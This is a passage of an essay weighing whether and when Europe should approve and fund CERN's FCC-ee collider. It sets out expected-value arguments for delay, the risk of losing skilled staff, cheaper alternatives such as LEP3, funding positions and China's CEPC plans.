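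The answer changes if the initial chance is 10% instead of 20%, because building now then loses 3.5 billion on average. Someone who starts with that estimate wouldn't build yet anyway, so any experiment with some chance of seeing a sign is a reason to wait. Two ministers with different initial estimates could therefore agree about what the other experiment can do and still disagree about waiting for it.

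### A pause of twenty years

In *Particle physicists want money for bigger collider* (2019), Hossenfelder suggested pausing particle physics and reconsidering in about 20 years, when physicists might have better technology or firmer predictions.

The length of the delay matters a good deal. In the example above, a 20-year delay that reveals the truth is worth 11.5 billion instead of 15 billion. That is still more than 8 billion, but it leaves only 0.23 billion a year to maintain the expertise, about a sixth of CERN's budget.

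The most obvious source of new information is the HL-LHC, which starts too late to inform a decision in 2028. *Current view to FC @ CERN* (Lilienthal, 2024), from Germany's research ministry, suggested finishing the upgrade and starting its physics first. But if the figures in the example are roughly right, the HL-LHC would probably have to reveal more than half of what there is to find to justify delaying the FCC-ee. That would be difficult, because one of the main arguments for the FCC-ee is that it could detect decays hidden in the debris of the HL-LHC's proton collisions.

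Better technology is a separate reason to wait, and it can justify a delay even if nobody learns anything about the physics in the meantime. If the loss of 15 billion is the price of a collider that finds nothing, that price would have to fall by about 39% for a 20-year delay to break even, before counting the cost of keeping the team.

Hossenfelder's main hope is plasma wakefield acceleration, in which particles gain energy from a wave in an ionised gas over a much shorter distance than in an ordinary accelerator. A commenter on her post replied that one experiment had reached only 2 to 3 GeV over 10 metres, and he thought the method was decades away from producing enough collisions. It has advanced since then, and a new facility in Beijing will be able to test it on positrons, according to Biagini, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Eleventh Meeting of the CEPC-SppC International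 Advisory Committee*. A collider based on the method would still need much more development.

She also hopes for better superconductors. The Beijing laboratory has built a test magnet that combines two kinds of superconductor and reaches more than 14 teslas, compared with about 8 teslas for the LHC's magnets. That is a record for such a combination, but the coils performed worse after a quench, a sudden loss of superconductivity. Stronger magnets would mainly help the FCC-hh. The FCC-ee needs only weak ones, and better magnets would not cut the cost of its tunnel.

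The two sides disagree less about timing than they seem to. Twenty years from Hossenfelder's post is 2039, only six or seven years after construction of the FCC-ee would start, in 2032 or 2033. Some useful information will also arrive even if the project isn't paused. Guimarães da Costa (2026) reports in *Impressions from the FCC Week* that engineers are drilling 27 boreholes and surveying more than 80 km of ground, and will have a new geological model early in 2027. They will still be able to raise, lower or tilt the tunnel at that point. Since bad rock could use up most of the margin in CERN's estimate, the geological work may offer better value for money than any other available source of information.

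Approval in 2028 would not commit all the money at once. CERN plans to spend 2029 to 2032 on the technical design, and governments could still withdraw before the digging starts. Withdrawing then would be embarrassing, but much cheaper than stopping halfway, as the United States did in Texas. The decision may also slip, and one schedule that Guimarães da Costa cites already puts it in the second quarter of 2029.

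### Whether the skills would survive

The usual objection to a pause is that the people who know how to build colliders would leave. A commenter called Frederic told Hossenfelder that he expected skilled staff to leave and students to choose other fields, so that starting again would cost more than the better technology saved. Hossenfelder answered that a tenth of today's particle physicists would be enough to pass on the knowledge, and that scientists write papers to preserve it. She later said that she had made up the 10% on the spot and meant it for a time when no collider was running.

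Frederic seems right that papers alone don't preserve what engineers know. A published design rarely includes the reasons an engineer rejected earlier versions. But how much knowledge a project loses when its staff disperse depends on when the pause comes and where they can go in the meantime.

The HL-LHC will need physicists and operators until 2041, but accelerator builders would run out of work sooner because most of the upgrade will be finished by 2030. The present plan leaves five to seven years between the end of the HL-LHC and the first FCC-ee beams, which CERN would spend building. Physics Today explains that CERN chose the 2028 date to avoid a longer gap. A ten-year delay would extend the gap to 15–17 years.

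Congress's cancellation of the Super Collider in 1993 did lasting damage to American particle physics. Canelli, who started her doctorate near Chicago a few years later, writes that the cancellation "fractured the long-term vision" for the field in the United States. Still, many American physicists went on to work at the LHC, to which their government contributed about half a billion dollars.

The other case is China's Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), a machine much like the FCC-ee that physicists in Beijing have spent more than ten years designing. In 2025 they learned that it would not be in the next five-year plan. By June 2026 they had offered their detector design to the FCC under a new name, AGORA, and had begun to adapt it. So far, the skills have moved instead of disappearing. Biagini and colleagues, who advise the project, recommend sending young staff to laboratories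 such as CERN for a year at a time, but warn that none of this will work without money for permanent jobs.

In both cases there was another collider to join. If Europe paused and nobody else was building one, there would be none to join, and Frederic's worry would be much more serious.

### A cheaper machine

Riordan, a historian of physics, wants CERN to prepare a "Plan B". He has more doubts about the funding than about the physics. CERN hopes that countries outside its membership will pay about a third of the FCC's cost, but non-members paid just under 12% of the LHC's material costs. He points out that Russia has since left and that the United States is unwilling to help.

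His cheapest alternative is LEP3, an electron-positron collider in the existing LHC tunnel. It would reach at most 240 GeV, which is enough to produce Higgs bosons but not top quarks. The others are linear colliders, which can reach higher energies if they are extended because electrons lose little energy to radiation when they travel in a straight line. *First comments on a descoped/staged FCC-ee* reproduces a comparison that CERN's management presented in December 2025.

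| Machine | First beams | Years of operation | Construction, billion francs | Operation, billion francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | 2046 | 15 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Reduced FCC-ee | 2046 | 21 | 12.85 | 10.3 |
| Linear Collider Facility | 2045 | 21 | 9.4, plus 5.4 for higher energy | 11.4 |
| CLIC (linear) | 2045 | 22 | 7.5, plus 7.1 for higher energy | 10.6 |
| LEP3 | 2047 | 15 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

LEP3 would cost about a quarter as much to build as the FCC-ee, and each of its experiments would get about a quarter as many collisions at the energy for making Higgs bosons. The two would start at about the same time, so choosing LEP3 would postpone digging the FCC-ee's tunnel without delaying a Higgs factory.

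### Building the FCC-ee in stages

The CERN Council's fallback is the reduced FCC-ee. It would have two experiments instead of four and use 40% less power, but it would produce collisions at 36.5% of the full rate. Matching the full machine's data on the Z, W and Higgs bosons would therefore take 23 years instead of nine. Construction would cost 2.45 billion francs less, but the longer run would add 1.2 billion to operating costs, cancelling about half of the saving.

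The physicists who worked this out are closely involved in the FCC. They found that another 3 megawatts of power per beam would cost 50 million francs and shorten the run from 23 years to 21, which they think would save about a billion francs.

They object most strongly to dropping the top-quark run. A precise top-quark mass sharpens predictions for other particles, and they estimate that it would typically raise the energy at which the FCC-ee could detect new physics by 60%. They propose postponing the run instead. CERN would design the machine to allow it but would not buy the extra equipment, at 1.26 billion francs, until it was needed, up to 23 years after opening. At a discount rate of 2.8%, a payment made 23 years later costs little more than half as much in present terms. CERN could also cancel the run if the results by then gave no reason for it. Arrow and Fisher would consider this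 a sensible delay, since the information would come from the machine's own earlier stages and work would continue in the meantime.

Governments will get a comparison of the full and reduced versions before they decide. CERN Council president Fountas (2026) explains in *Regrouping for success* that some member states need an options analysis for their own approval procedures. According to CERN's description of the process, the Council had earlier asked the physicists for ranked alternatives as well as a preferred collider. But Fountas calls the analysis an exercise on paper and says the Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel.

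That comparison is narrow. Britain's *Green Book*, for instance, normally expects an option in which things continue as they are. A fuller analysis would include LEP3 and a delay of five or ten years among the options. A few years of design work on LEP3 would cost very little beside 15.3 billion francs, and it would give CERN something to build if the preferred project wasn't funded. The objection to doing that work is mostly tactical, since a well-developed alternative would make it easier for reluctant governments to reject the preferred project.

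### The tunnel as an option on the next machine

The FCC-ee's tunnel would also let CERN build the FCC-hh later. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* values what the second machine could reuse at about 2.5 billion francs.

The figures from CERN's management allow a rough check. If CERN built the FCC-ee first, the FCC-hh would cost another 19.4 billion francs. If it built LEP3 first, the FCC-hh would cost 28.4 billion, because CERN would still have to dig the tunnel. Choosing the FCC-ee over LEP3 would cost 11.2 billion more at first and save 9 billion later. The saving would come in about 2074. Discounted to 2024, it is worth about 2.3 billion, close to the study's figure.

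Both figures assume that CERN will build the FCC-hh. If the chance of that is one in two, the tunnel is worth a little over 1 billion as an option, and the measurements that the FCC-ee can make and LEP3 can't have to justify most of the extra 11.2 billion.

The FCC-ee could also provide information about whether the FCC-hh is worth building. Suppose the FCC-hh costs 20 billion and has a one in ten chance of finding something worth 150 billion. Building it without further information would lose 5 billion on average. If the FCC-ee's results showed in advance whether the FCC-hh would succeed, CERN would build it only if it would, and the expected gain would be 13 billion. The FCC-ee can't be that reliable, because particles within the FCC-hh's reach might have no effect that the FCC-ee could measure. But even partial information could be worth more than the savings from reusing the tunnel.

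This is why Strassler thinks it is too early either to praise the FCC-hh or to call it a waste of money. He expects any discovery before 2060 to change its goals. Some light particles that the FCC-ee might find would be hard to study at a proton collider. If it found them, CERN might want a different machine, perhaps one that doesn't need the tunnel.

Building the FCC-ee would also make the FCC-hh easier to justify. Once the tunnel exists, its cost is sunk and the FCC-hh looks 9 billion francs cheaper. The LHC also looked cheaper because CERN could put it in LEP's tunnel. Governments in the 2060s would be right to ignore the sunk cost, but ministers who vote for the FCC-ee in 2028 should realise that they are making a second large bill more likely.

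### What else the money could buy

In Scientific American's *The World Doesn’t Need a New Gigantic Particle Collider*, Hossenfelder suggests spending the money on an international centre for climate prediction and a centre for modelling epidemics. The climate centre would cost about $1 billion over ten years, so the FCC-ee's construction cost of about $19 billion would pay for 19 of them. Within physics, she prefers high-precision measurements at low energies, and her blog post adds large radio telescopes and experiments on dark matter.

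Some of the small experiments that compete with a collider for money could also show whether there is something for it to find. A measurement of the electron's electric dipole moment, or a laboratory search for dark matter, could do this for a tiny fraction of the collider's price. This is the kind of outside information that makes waiting worthwhile. Strassler doesn't accept these experiments as substitutes, because the dipole moment is a single quantity and the FCC-ee would measure many at once, including effects on the Higgs boson that the small experiments can't detect. He thinks physicists should do both.

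The money might not go to any of these, however. When a reader asked Strassler what else it could buy, he replied that cancelling a big science project "almost never produces a flood of money for other science projects". He cited the Super Collider as an example but gave no figures.

Events after 1993 mostly support him, though a single cancellation is weak evidence. Congress had already voted $640 million for the Super Collider that year, and it told the Department of Energy to spend this on closing the project down. About $9.8 billion of the last cost estimate was still unspent. The United States later put half a billion dollars into the LHC, about 5% of that amount. Congress cancelled the Super Collider partly to cut the deficit, so much of the rest was presumably never spent. The American medical research budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, but it had powerful supporters of its own,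 and nobody can trace the added money to the Super Collider.

Whether the money for the FCC-ee could be spent on other fields probably depends on which part of it is meant. Guimarães da Costa says CERN needs 4 to 5 billion francs from outside its own budget. The other 10 or 11 billion would come from what member states already pay to CERN every year. If the FCC-ee fell through, CERN would spend most of that on something else in particle physics, unless governments cut their contributions. But other European research could directly use the 3 billion euros in the draft EU budget, so a climatologist has a much better reason to object to that part than to the rest.

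Even if, as Strassler argues, other scientists have little to gain from stopping the collider, it still costs just as much. If a government spent the savings on hospitals or returned them to taxpayers, patients or taxpayers would be better off, and an economist counts that benefit as part of the collider's opportunity cost.

### Weinberg's criteria

Someone still has to choose between sciences, and the best-known attempt to say how is more than sixty years old. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, published his criteria for scientific choice in 1963. Two of them are internal to a field: whether it is ready for rapid progress, and whether its scientists are any good. The other three are external:

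- Technological merit: whether the results would help to make something useful.
- Scientific merit: how much the results would help neighbouring sciences.
- Social merit: what the work would do for people's welfare and for relations between countries.

Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight, because scientists in almost any field will say that their field is ready to advance and their work is excellent. He rated molecular biology very highly. He rated high-energy physics well on the internal criteria but poorly on the external ones, because its results had little bearing on other sciences and no visible use. He accepted that its social merit would rise if countries built the next large accelerator together.

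The FCC-ee would get a similar assessment today. Nobody seriously doubts the competence of CERN's engineers, and the technology is fairly mature. The results would matter to cosmologists but hardly to chemists or biologists. Of the external criteria, CERN does best on international cooperation. Thomson also argues for technological merit, telling governments, according to WinFuture, that their companies could gain from work on high-temperature superconductors, which have uses in energy supply and medicine. But this benefit is a by-product of the collider, and a government could also pay for superconductor research directly.

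The criteria have no weights, so two honest judges can reach opposite rankings. They also require forecasting how a field will benefit neighbouring fields, which nobody can do. Weinberg was right about molecular biology, but he could not have taken account of the Web when he gave high-energy physics a low mark for usefulness.

His more lasting complaint may be that expert panels usually come from the field they assess, so they can compare projects within it but have no reason to ask whether the field deserves the money.

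### How the funders are deciding

For CERN's strategy process, particle physicists sent in more than 260 submissions, and a group appointed by the CERN Council turned them into recommendations. The group compared the proposed colliders on discovery potential, competitiveness, financial feasibility, technical readiness, support among physicists, and whether they led towards much higher energies. These criteria did not include a benefit-cost ratio or a comparison between colliders and telescopes.

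Guimarães da Costa reports that particle physicists in 24 of the 25 member states support the FCC-ee, and those in 20 support the whole programme including the FCC-hh. This is good evidence that the FCC-ee is the best of the proposed colliders, but much weaker evidence that Europe should build a collider at all, because physicists from other fields had no vote. Biagini et al. warn their Chinese colleagues that fellow scientists are often among the fiercest opponents of expensive projects, because they fear for their own funding.

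Finance ministries have mainly asked whether they can afford the Future Circular Collider (FCC). In February 2024 the German research ministry told the CERN Council that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable". Lilienthal put Germany's share at 4 to 5 billion euros, or 15 to 19 years of its present contribution to CERN. He cited strict constitutional limits on borrowing and competing demands from defence and legally required climate protection. He expected CERN's funding to stay constant at best. Three other member states said they were undecided, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*.

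Two years later the Council adopted the strategy unanimously, but the vote committed no money, so it was less of a change of heart than it seems. Switzerland has gone further than most countries. In 2024 its parliament passed a law that lets the federal government, instead of local authorities, approve important CERN construction on Swiss soil, according to E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026).

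On 18 December 2025 CERN announced that private donors had pledged some 860 million euros ($1 billion) towards the FCC. They include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's fund, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN had never before had private support for a flagship project. It calls the sums "potential contributions", and the project still needs the member states' approval. Later writers have been less careful. Fountas describes the pledges as already secured, and Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, writes that CERN has received the money.

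The pledges cover about 5% of the construction cost. If the draft EU budget passes, the pledges and the 3 billion euros in that budget would together fill most of the gap of 4 to 5 billion francs. But Lilienthal warned that EU money for the FCC would conflict with national spending, and that outside donors "will not 'save us'".

Prestige is also an openly acknowledged reason to hurry, because a country that waits may lose its place. In Bern, Thomson argued that Europe leads the world in particle physics and needs a major project to defend that position. Governments do pay for leadership, but no cost-benefit study includes it as a benefit, and it would be odd if one did, since another region loses whatever rank Europe gains.

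China was the obvious rival. Its planners had left the CEPC out of an earlier five-year plan, and China Daily's *Exclusion of particle collider in Five-Year Plan 'not fatal'* (2016) reported that the team would have to wait until 2020 for another chance at large state funding. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences chose not to put the project forward for the 2026–2030 plan. An international committee had given it an excellent scientific evaluation, so the proposal's quality was evidently not the deciding factor. Banks mentions a long debate in China about whether the CEPC was right for the country, in which the Nobel laureate Chen-Ning Yang was a prominent critic. Some of the money could still go to particle physics, since CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) lists a smaller collider, the Super Tau-Charm Facility, among the projects China will consider for the same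 period.

Lilienthal advised Europe in 2024 to see what China decided before committing. China now seems to be waiting for Europe. Wang Yifang, who leads the CEPC, told CERN Courier that his team would apply again in 2030, but that if CERN had approved the FCC by then, the team would try to join it and give up its own machine. If the CERN Council postpones its decision into the 2030s, it may therefore find out whether China will build a Higgs factory. If China does, the FCC-ee would be worth much less, because most of its measurements would no longer be new.
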